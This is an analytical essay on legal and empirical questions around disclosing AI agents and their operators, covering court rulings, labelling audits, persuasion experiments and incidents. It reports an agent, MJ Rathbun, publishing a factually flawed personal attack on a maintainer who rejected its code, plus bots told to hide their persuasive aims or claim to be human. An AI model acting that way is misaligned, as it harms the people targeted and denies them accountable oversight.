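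Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in acting. The law failed because it punished content that might harm a candidate but not content that helped one, and because California had not shown that defamation law, fact-checking or public education would be inadequate. California asked the judge to treat the satire label like a campaign finance disclosure, under exacting scrutiny. He refused, writing that strict scrutiny applies to transparency laws that compel speech. The label would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and he concluded that it "would kill the joke".

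His statement about transparency laws is too broad if it includes "paid for by" lines, because the Ninth Circuit applied exacting scrutiny to San Francisco's requirement for them. Together, the two rulings suggest that in the western states, requirements to disclose who paid for political speech face an easier test than most other compelled statements in such speech. A label reading "written by an AI" does not identify who paid, so it would probably face the harder test.

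Courts reached similar results elsewhere in 2026:

- In January a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, which required a disclaimer throughout a video in letters as large as the largest text on screen. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the judge's view that the law punished a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm. The state's own expert had agreed that better media literacy would help voters spot deepfakes.
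- In September a judge found that Montana's law, which requires disclaimers on AI-made attack advertisements near an election, probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Dan Bartel, a former legislator, had mailed out AI images such as a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), the account given by Bartel's lawyers, explains that the picture was a criticism of support for a gas tax.
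- Minnesota's ban remains in force. In February the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend it because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The ruling did not decide whether the ban is constitutional, and a separate challenge by X Corp. continues.

The California and Montana orders protect only the people who sued. O'Neil (2026) notes this limit on the Montana order in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*. Other speakers in those states still have to decide whether to follow a law that a judge has found flawed.

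A companion California law, AB 2655, tried to make large platforms block election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down for a different reason, that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. A state that wants platforms to police operators therefore has to comply with Section 230 as well as the First Amendment.

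### Whether an AI's output is speech

Most of these tests would not apply if text from a language model were not speech. Critics of AI companies cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said that it had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech, according to Legal Newsline, and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they are.

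Conway's ruling decided less than its critics feared, because she made it at an early stage and let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as the Free Speech Center at MTSU reports. The case has reportedly settled, according to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so no appeals court will review the ruling. The same argument has come up in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, where a widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

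The mother's lawyers argued that speech requires a human being who means to communicate something, citing a 1983 case in which a court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat whose owners charged for performances, had free speech rights. The National Constitution Center reports that the company's lawyers called the comparison misplaced. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), accept that a program has no rights of its own. But they argue that the First Amendment still covers its output because of the rights of the company that shapes the model, the users who want to read what it writes, and the users who speak with its help. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, adds that the alternative is letting the government decide what answers an AI may give. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their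 chatbots*, argues instead that companies should be held responsible for the harm their chatbots do.

An operator usually has a stronger claim than Character Technologies did. A campaign that loads an agent with its positions is using the model to convey a message it already has, much as McIntyre used a printer. The claim weakens as the instructions get vaguer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides which posts those are. Instructions such as "be helpful and post about local politics" raise a similar question, which no court has settled.

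### Does an operator have a right to anonymity?

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo made the best-known case for caution in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They argue that requiring bots to identify themselves can unmask people, even though such a rule leaves the message itself alone. If a regulator suspects that an account is a bot and the person behind it denies this, the easiest way for that person to prove it is to reveal who they are. Lamo and Calo also warn that labels make it easier for platforms and foreign governments to filter out all labeled speech, including satire and art. They accept some regulation but want lawmakers to aim it at particular harms and settings.

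Disclosure can also lead to retaliation. Smith, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, describes a group called Accountable America, which in 2008 used campaign finance reports to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors and threaten to publicise their names, hoping to scare them out of giving.

Defenders of disclosure reply that McIntyre's leaflets were visibly unsigned and came from one person at one meeting. An operator with 300 personas misleads readers about how many people hold an opinion, and readers who don't know this can't correct for it. Scalia argued more generally in his dissent that anonymity makes it easier to do wrong without answering for it. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that deliberate lies are not automatically outside the First Amendment. A state would therefore need to show fraud or some other concrete harm, and inventing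 personas may not be enough.

I think people keep the right to publish anonymously when they use an agent, but that right has always had limits. State courts let a plaintiff with a well-supported defamation claim learn an anonymous poster's identity, under tests from *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) and *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). Foreign operators abroad have an even weaker claim to anonymity, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating overseas have no First Amendment rights. Americans do, however, have a right to receive what those organisations publish.

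### Which operator duties look defensible

Among possible disclosure rules, the one with the best legal support would require an agent doing paid election work to name whoever is paying. *Citizens United*, *Gaspee* and *No on E* all allow this requirement for advertisements, and one line at the start of a conversation takes up far less of the message than the donor list San Francisco required in *No on E*. The rule would need a spending threshold, and it should depend on payment for running the agent, because a rule based on paid placement would miss agents that post from free accounts. Requiring an agent that is selling something to identify the seller is about as safe under *Zauderer*, and so is requiring a label on material from a foreign principal under *Meese*, if the wording is neutral.

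Requiring operators to keep their configuration and payment records, and to hand them over when an investigator has specific grounds, also looks defensible because it resembles the affidavit the Court accepted in Colorado. Requiring operators to send all those records to a government office in advance would invite the objection that led the Court to strike down California's donor disclosure requirement.

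It is harder to judge whether courts would uphold a rule requiring every agent to disclose that it is an AI. The *Riley* footnote on fundraisers supports such a rule, and the disclosure is short and factual. The deepfake rulings weigh against it when the speech is political and unpaid. Courts are more likely to uphold a narrower rule that bars an agent in a private conversation from denying that it is a machine when someone sincerely asks, because that rule would interfere much less with art and satire.

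A law that required hobbyists to put their names on an unpaid agent's posts would very likely fail under *McIntyre*. A state could instead require someone who runs many accounts to disclose that the accounts share an operator. Readers would get the information they most lack, and the operator would stay anonymous. A court might still apply strict scrutiny, and the state would need evidence that hiding the shared operator does real harm.

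## Audits and experiments on disclosure

A state that wants to require operators to disclose something may have to show a court that hidden operators do harm and that the disclosure would help. Audits count how often disclosures appear where a law or a platform's policy calls for them. In experiments, researchers show people messages with and without a disclosure and compare their reactions.

### Paid posts and political advertisements

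Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts across many brands. Outsiders rarely see the contracts between brands and influencers, so the researchers built a classifier to identify posts that were probably sponsored but carried no disclosure. Their preferred estimate is that 96% of sponsored posts were undisclosed, with a lower bound of 82%. The undisclosed share fell only slightly over time, although regulators were enforcing the rules more strictly.

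The estimated share of sponsored posts without a disclosure ranges from 82% to 96%, depending on the classifier. The classifier could mistake a fan's unpaid post for an undisclosed advertisement or miss a paid post that reads like a fan's. Even at the lower bound, fewer than one sponsored post in five carried a disclosure.

In 2024 the European Commission and consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* reports that 97% of them published commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, 38% of the influencers did not use platform labels such as Instagram's "paid partnership" toggle. Only 34% of profiles showed the disclosure without making the reader scroll or click "read more".

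The sweep's 80% failure rate is a share of influencers, while the 96% reported by Ershov and colleagues is a share of posts, so the two can't be compared directly. An influencer who discloses nine paid posts out of ten fails the sweep. In February 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported "rampant violations of disclosure rules" in paid creator campaigns with more than 2 billion views on TikTok.

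Political advertisers on Facebook disclosed far more often. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million advertisements that 215,030 advertisers ran between July 2020 and February 2021. Facebook required political advertisers to confirm their identity, declare their advertisements and name who paid, and it searched for undeclared ones.

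Facebook made the wrong decision on 83% of the undeclared advertisements that it or the researchers considered political, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*. It missed 116,963 political advertisements and wrongly flagged 40,191 others, including some public health messages. It was right about roughly 32,000. But the advertisements it missed were equal to only about 3% of the 4.2 million political ones in the sample, because nearly all the buyers had declared theirs. Facebook can show every buyer a declaration form because it sells the space. Brands that pay influencers directly and operators that use free accounts don't see such a form.

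Some advertisers stopped declaring their political advertisements when doing so became a disadvantage. Facebook banned political advertising for about four months around the 2020 US election. Afterwards, 1,018 advertisers that had run only political advertisements before the vote ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

The researchers looked at obviously political pages, such as those of candidates and parties, to find advertisements that Facebook had missed. Like Facebook, they could have missed a campaign page disguised as a neighbourhood news site. They checked whether advertisers declared their political advertisements, but could not tell whether the name given was the original funder's.

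### Labels on AI-made images and video

Platforms' AI labels concern how a post was made, regardless of who paid for it. Auditors can test these labels in two ways. They can sample posts and judge which ones are AI-made, which shows what users encounter but relies on the auditors' judgment. Or they can upload files they know are AI-made, which avoids that problem but tests only files that come straight from the generator.

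*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) used the first approach on Instagram and TikTok. AI Forensics' follow-up, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, studied 354 automated TikTok accounts whose posts drew 4.5 billion views. Indicator uploaded its own files in October 2025 and March 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

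| Audit | What it checked | Share carrying an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | AI content in top search results | About half on TikTok, 23% on Instagram |
| AI Forensics, August 2025 | Over 43,000 posts by automated TikTok accounts | 45% of AI content; TikTok itself labelled under 1.38% |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 uploads to five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 uploads to the same platforms | About 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
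| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 realistic fakes on sensitive subjects | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to four platforms | 61% |

Platforms seem to be getting better at labelling uploaded AI-generated files, though Rijsbosch and colleagues tested a different set of platforms from Indicator's, using files from ten generators. In the latest test, Instagram labelled 82% of the files and X labelled 41%. Platforms sometimes recognised the output of their own company's tools better than that of a rival's. In the March test, Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, a standards body for news metadata.

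The 33% figure for realistic fakes is the more worrying one because it comes from posts already in circulation. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the posts with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of the researchers judged them by hand. With only 43 realistic fakes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. The sample also leaves out the most convincing fakes, since the researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs. Five posts they had marked as unclear or genuine carried a platform's AI label.

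These audits cover images and video. An agent arguing in a comment thread produces text, which none of them checked.

### Whether agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, drawing on public material and correspondence with their developers. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally leave that disclosure to their customers, the operators.

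Agents also leave technical traces that websites can use to recognise them. Seven of the 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses for this purpose. Six instead presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from residential or local addresses. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that websites could check where they came from. The signature identifies OpenAI's product but doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following.

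Staufer and colleagues reviewed documents but did not test behaviour, so an agent with no documented disclosure may still disclose. Only four developers sent substantive corrections. Testing would matter because an operator's instructions can change the model's behaviour. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that models should always say they are AI when asked directly, whatever role the operator has given them, and finds that current systems do not do this reliably.

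### Who directed the posts on Moltbook

Posts on Moltbook are supposed to come from AI, and researchers have tried to work out how many were directed by people.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for signs of human prompting. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can also make an agent post at any moment by typing an instruction. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap.

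An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours has an average gap of 4 hours, a standard deviation of about 0.4 hours, and a coefficient of variation of about 0.1. Another agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average but a coefficient of about 1.4. Li read anything below 0.5 as autonomous and anything above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Li analyzed 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. The method needs at least five posts from an agent, which excluded 82% of the 55,932 agents in the data. Of the rest, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between. The 5,387 human-influenced agents are just under 10% of all agents in the data, so the results don't establish that people directed most of Moltbook.

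Irregular timing is also weak evidence that a person is involved. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, a failed request is being retried, or somebody shut a laptop. For example, an agent might post every four hours, then go silent for 64 hours while its owner's laptop is closed for the weekend. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 64 hours give a coefficient of variation of about 1.4, so Li's method would class the agent as human-influenced although nobody prompted it.

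*Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted and commented irregularly, yet at speeds no person could match. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Because this analysis included comments and Li's timing measure did not, the results do not directly conflict, but they show that automated activity can look very irregular.

Li had no set of posts whose authorship was known, so the main check relied on an accidental outage. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach, and every owner then had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular posting patterns, against 36.9% overall. Li infers that agents under close human direction came back first. But reconnecting shows only that an owner was paying attention that day, and an attentive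 owner may still leave the writing to the agent. Li also attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before their operators did, which is hard to reconcile with the first inference.

Other estimates vary enormously:

- *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 66.1% of 174,458 agents as coordinated "puppets". Most of them earned the flag by posting several times within seconds, which the paper treats as a sign of automation. The figure resembles Li's 54.8% but measures something close to the opposite.
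- Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, put the share of agents that people probably controlled at 8.8% by one method and 20.1% by another.

No single percentage could settle the matter, because "directed" can mean two things. Li looks for somebody prompting the agent at the time of the post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) emphasises the configuration an owner writes beforehand. An agent following that configuration may post at perfectly regular intervals and still promote exactly the view its owner wrote down. Regular timing therefore cannot rule out the kind of human authorship that matters for disclosure. This fits the argument of Zerhoudi and colleagues that some private instruction could have produced almost any post.

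Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the owner had given the agent no public biography. The researchers think much of this resemblance comes from everyday use, as an agent accumulates its owner's files, requests and turns of phrase. If they are right, owners can influence what their agents say, and how they say it, without deciding to.

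Timing was more useful for linking accounts to each other. Li found four accounts that had produced 32.4% of the comments collected in the early part of the study, almost all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. That points to one script and probably one operator, although the comments varied more than usual. A state could use this sort of evidence to enforce a rule on disclosing shared operators, as long as the operator doesn't add random delays.

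### Sponsor lines and donor names

Readers often fail to notice that somebody paid for what they are reading. The advertising researchers Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news page containing a paid article with a disclosure, and fewer than 8% recognised the article as advertising. Many consumers also could not detect sponsorship in Twitter influencers' posts when there was no disclosure, according to INFORMS's *New Study Finds that Over 95% of Sponsored Influencer Posts on Twitter* (2025). A sponsor line therefore gives readers information they would otherwise lack, but only if its wording and position make them notice it.

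Naming donors can change how persuasive a message is. In an experiment published in 2015, the political scientists Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that an attack advertisement from an unknown group worked better than the same kind of attack from a candidate. The advantage disappeared when they also gave people information about the group's donors. A bland name such as Americans for Responsible Leadership can thus make an attack more persuasive, and a rule that requires only the group's name may leave that advantage intact.

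### What an "AI-generated" label changes

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

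On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so an effect of two points or more in either direction is unlikely. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older people, however, moved about three points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views. They also called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

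A written message is not a conversation. In July 2026 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot worked identically for everyone and had instructions to hide its goal of persuading them. Only the notice on the screen differed:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position (out of 100) |
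|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card and a banner identifying the bot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the bot's purpose and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI notice had no measurable effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points, a limit they had set in advance. Participants didn't overlook the notice, since 97.8% recalled it, but they probably already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group with no notice, at least 98% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

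Revealing the bot's purpose and instructions halved its persuasive effect. People who saw them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. This is the strongest experimental evidence so far for disclosing something about an agent's configuration. But the notice revealed the bot's purpose, its method and the order to conceal its goal all at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The order to conceal may account for much of the drop in persuasion, because a notice without it would have been less embarrassing for the operator.

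*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flatters its users, with 2,610 participants. A plain AI label again changed nothing. A label warning about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. People may be more guarded when told that somebody is trying to change their mind than when told about a flaw in the software.

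### The penalty for disclosing

An AI label seldom makes an argument less persuasive, but it often reduces trust in the person who made it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed AI use, because audiences saw their work as less legitimate. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A legal duty to disclose therefore doesn't remove the stigma by making disclosure routine, at least not at first.

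In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy found that AI disclaimers on political advertisements lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran them. A candidate who obeys a disclaimer law may therefore lose ground to a rival who uses the same software but breaks the law.

The largest recorded loss from disclosure comes from an experiment that Xueming Luo and three co-authors published in 2019. More than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by nearly 80% when it identified itself at the start of the call, because customers became curt and thought the same bot knew less.

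This seems to clash with the British experiment, in which an AI notice changed nothing, but two differences probably explain most of the gap. The customers in 2019 had no reason to suspect a machine until they were told, whereas nearly all the British participants in 2026 knew they were chatting with one. The customers could also hang up, while the British participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their design could not show whether a notice makes people leave. For a campaign texting voters, the number who stop replying may matter more than how much the rest change their views.

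The penalty for disclosure is smaller on social media. TikTok posts with an AI disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, which summarises research in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. That still gives creators a reason to omit the label, and only 10% of those in the TikTok audit applied it consistently.

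Low compliance can also affect how readers judge unlabelled posts. When only some posts carry a credibility warning, people find the others more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. If platforms label a third of the realistic fakes on sensitive subjects, the other two thirds may therefore seem more credible. AI labels can also mislead readers about the posts that carry them. In research reported by The Debrief, disclosing AI involvement made true statements less credible and false ones more credible.

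Experiments also make labels look more effective than they are in practice, because they ensure that people see them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed their label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram appeared only in a post's description, where most people scrolling past would not look.

### Naming the operator

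None of these studies tests a notice naming the person or firm that runs the agent, which is the disclosure that would matter most for agents. The audits check whether a label exists, and they cannot be used to check whether a name on it would be true. The experiments mostly vary a label that says only "AI". Participants in the British experiment learned only that the bot came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so they could not react to the campaign's identity.

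The donor experiment, the closest substitute, suggests that a name alone would do little. Few voters have heard of the firms that run texting agents, and an unfamiliar name that sounds pleasant may even help the message. A name should matter more when it reveals a motive, for example that a property developer is paying for an agent that argues about zoning.

Researchers could test this with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's design. One group would see only an AI notice, a second would see the operator's name, and a third would see the names of the operator and its client. A fourth group could learn that the same operator runs 300 other accounts in the discussion, which a rule on shared operators would reveal. Participants would need to be free to leave.

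Such an experiment would still miss part of the value of disclosing a name, because both voters and reporters use disclosures. One reporter, for example, used Starboard's filing under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

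## Incidents in which an agent's operator was hard to identify

Audits count missing labels, but they usually can't identify who ran an unlabelled account. A few incidents have left enough evidence to trace a message back towards its operator. These cases can show that a kind of failure happens and how, but not how often, because researchers can only study incidents that somebody has noticed and described publicly. Operators who escaped notice are missing from the record, so the known cases probably make operators look easier to find than they are.

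### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. On his blog, The Shamblog, he explains that the project required a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for its volunteers. He had also written up the task as an easy first job for new programmers, which took him longer than making the fix would have.

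The agent then attacked Shambaugh by name in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The post contained obvious factual errors but persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the blog. Rathbun's accounts identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, the framework that most Moltbook agents use, but readers could not tell from them who operated it.

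The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made them up because it could not read his blog, which blocks AI programs. Ars Technica admitted that AI had produced the quotations and withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh could complain to an editor about the article, but he had nobody to contact about the agent's post.

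To search for Rathbun's operator, Shambaugh asked readers to help analyse the agent's record on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers share code. One of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the posting, but weaker evidence that nobody had told it what to post, since an operator could have typed an instruction at any point. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but the agent was often responding to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake.

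He asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To prove ownership, the owner could send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. The owner could do this anonymously, because the test proves only control of an account.

The agent's own statements didn't help identify its operator. In a GitHub comment, it argued that its operator bore less responsibility than an employer would, because an operator can't discipline an agent the way a boss disciplines a subordinate. It also claimed both to have received guidance from its operator and to have deployed itself.

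About six days after the attack, the operator posted an unsigned statement, which The Shamblog quotes at length. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not access the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several vendors.

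The operator had told the agent to find bugs, submit fixes, set its own reminders and blog often, so the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator supervised it mostly through remarks of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told it "you should act more professional".

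The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out, though one sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, but the statement is unsigned, so there is no known author to ask.

The operator also published the agent's persona file, which OpenClaw calls a "soul" document. The short, plain-English file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, support free speech, not "stand down" when it is right, and not be an asshole. It contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

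OpenClaw's standard persona file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, as did Rathbun's. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which might have shown who wrote those lines, but the operator published only one version. The agent had posted its own copy, which matched that version except that the last several lines were missing.

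**Shambaugh's odds.** Shambaugh considered three accounts of how the attack came about and put a probability on each:

| Account | Odds | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Long posts followed each other too quickly for a person; the agent apologised later and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll; the persona file explains the behaviour |
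| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions throughout the 59 hours, waited six days, and may have invented the statement and the file |
| A person wrote the attack, or prompted it in a chat window, and posed as an agent | 5% | Nothing like it had happened before; people were reportedly posing as agents on Moltbook |

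In the scenario he rated 75% likely, Shambaugh left open whether the operator wrote a combative persona or the agent edited itself into one. Misspellings in lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a person wrote them, while other lines read like a model's writing. He thought a mixture of the two was most likely.

These are one person's judgments, and he was the target of the attack. The evidence is strongest against a person posing as an agent, because of the speed and the 59 hours. The evidence on whether the attack was unprompted or ordered is much weaker, because it depends heavily on the operator's word and a file the operator supplied. Shambaugh also cites an estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots, but this appears to be Li's measure of irregular posting, so it adds little to the 5% estimate.

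Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The agent stopped work on GitHub at his request. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a record.

Using several vendors did more to hide the agent's overall activity than to hide any one post. A single model wrote the attack, and if a vendor hosted that model, the vendor probably logged the request. Shambaugh could not find out which vendor to ask, a problem canary tracing is meant to solve.

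### Clock Tower X

Clock Tower X's operator is much easier to trace, because the firm registered as a foreign agent. Its owner, Brad Parscale, managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign until that summer. The firm registered on September 18, 2025, for a $6 million contract from the advertising group Havas on behalf of the State of Israel, according to Sludge's *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). In the contract, it promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning it would try to influence chatbots' answers.

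In November 2025, Americans began receiving texts from senders with names like "John", "Sara" and "Matt", who claimed to belong to "Partners in Peace" or "Friends for Peace". Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* describes a three-day conversation between "John" and Jessica, a mother in Alabama. "John" offered her a "listening ear", told her not to trust many of the stories about Gaza, and sent her a video claiming that the suffering there was fabricated.

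The reporters found no organisation matching either name. They traced the texts by following the links to websites and a YouTube channel that Clock Tower X had made. Some recipients wrongly traced the texts to the National Collegiate Honors Council, which oversees a Nobel Peace Center programme called Partners in Peace, and the council received an influx of calls. In mid-December the senders switched to the name "Friends for Peace".

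The public can now name most of the chain, but not from any one document:

| Party | Part in the campaign | Where its name appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, through its foreign ministry | Principal | Filings, website footers, videos and at least one campaign email |
| Havas Media Germany | Intermediary that hired Clock Tower X | Filings |
| Clock Tower X | Main contractor | Filings, website footers, videos and at least one campaign email |
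| SparkFire | Ran the AI texting | A list of payments that became public in May 2026 |
| "Friends for Peace" | None, apparently | The texts |

The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) traces the payments using the May filing. Clock Tower X had received more than $15 million through Havas and had passed on $13 million. About $6 million went to SparkFire, and just under $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies, a firm run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields. More than $500,000 went to advertising from a subsidiary of Salem Media, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is chief strategy officer. Before this filing, nobody outside the campaign had publicly connected SparkFire with the texts, which had been going out for about six months.

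In June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new contract worth $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total. Adding the earlier $15 million gives the $46.5 million contract value that Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports. Parscale's firm named "HAVAS Media Network" as the foreign principal. It mentions Israel further down, where it describes its services as supporting Havas in a campaign against antisemitism. The schedule lists every payment as "Digital Advertising", so a reader of this filing alone would not learn that the money paid for AI-written text conversations.

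The U.S. Department of Justice index lists nearly 40 batches of the firm's informational materials between May 29 and August 2, 2026, all under the same general heading, so a reader who wanted more detail would have to search through them.

**Whether the texts carried the statement.** Clock Tower X evidently knew how to write the statement that the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires. The statement appears on the firm's web pages, such as an Allyvia page about putting computing centres in Israel, and at the end of an email headed *This is how we keep America safe* (2026). The printout of that email is dated April 23, and the department's stamp is dated May 29. Under the Act's 48-hour rule, the copy was late unless the firm had already filed the email or didn't send it until late May.

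The opening text that Responsible Statecraft quotes contains only a first name, the name of the group, a request for the recipient's views on Israel and a way to opt out. In one conversation, the sender acknowledged support from "Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel", so some recipients could learn of this support by continuing to reply. An anonymous lawyer who specialises in the Act told Responsible Statecraft that the texts themselves should carry the statement if Clock Tower X was behind them. The lawyer expected the Justice Department, if it acted at all, to send a letter asking the firm to comply.

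A later Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Ynetnews, found that the texts numbered in the millions and that AI wrote them under names including "Emma" and "Sarah". WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026) also describes them as AI-written and funded by Israel. SparkFire replied that "human team members" take part throughout the conversations. Beth Surdut, an artist who received one of the texts in June, told the sender that she didn't think he was real, and he tried to convince her that he was. She was not told who had paid for that reply, whether software or one of SparkFire's staff wrote it.

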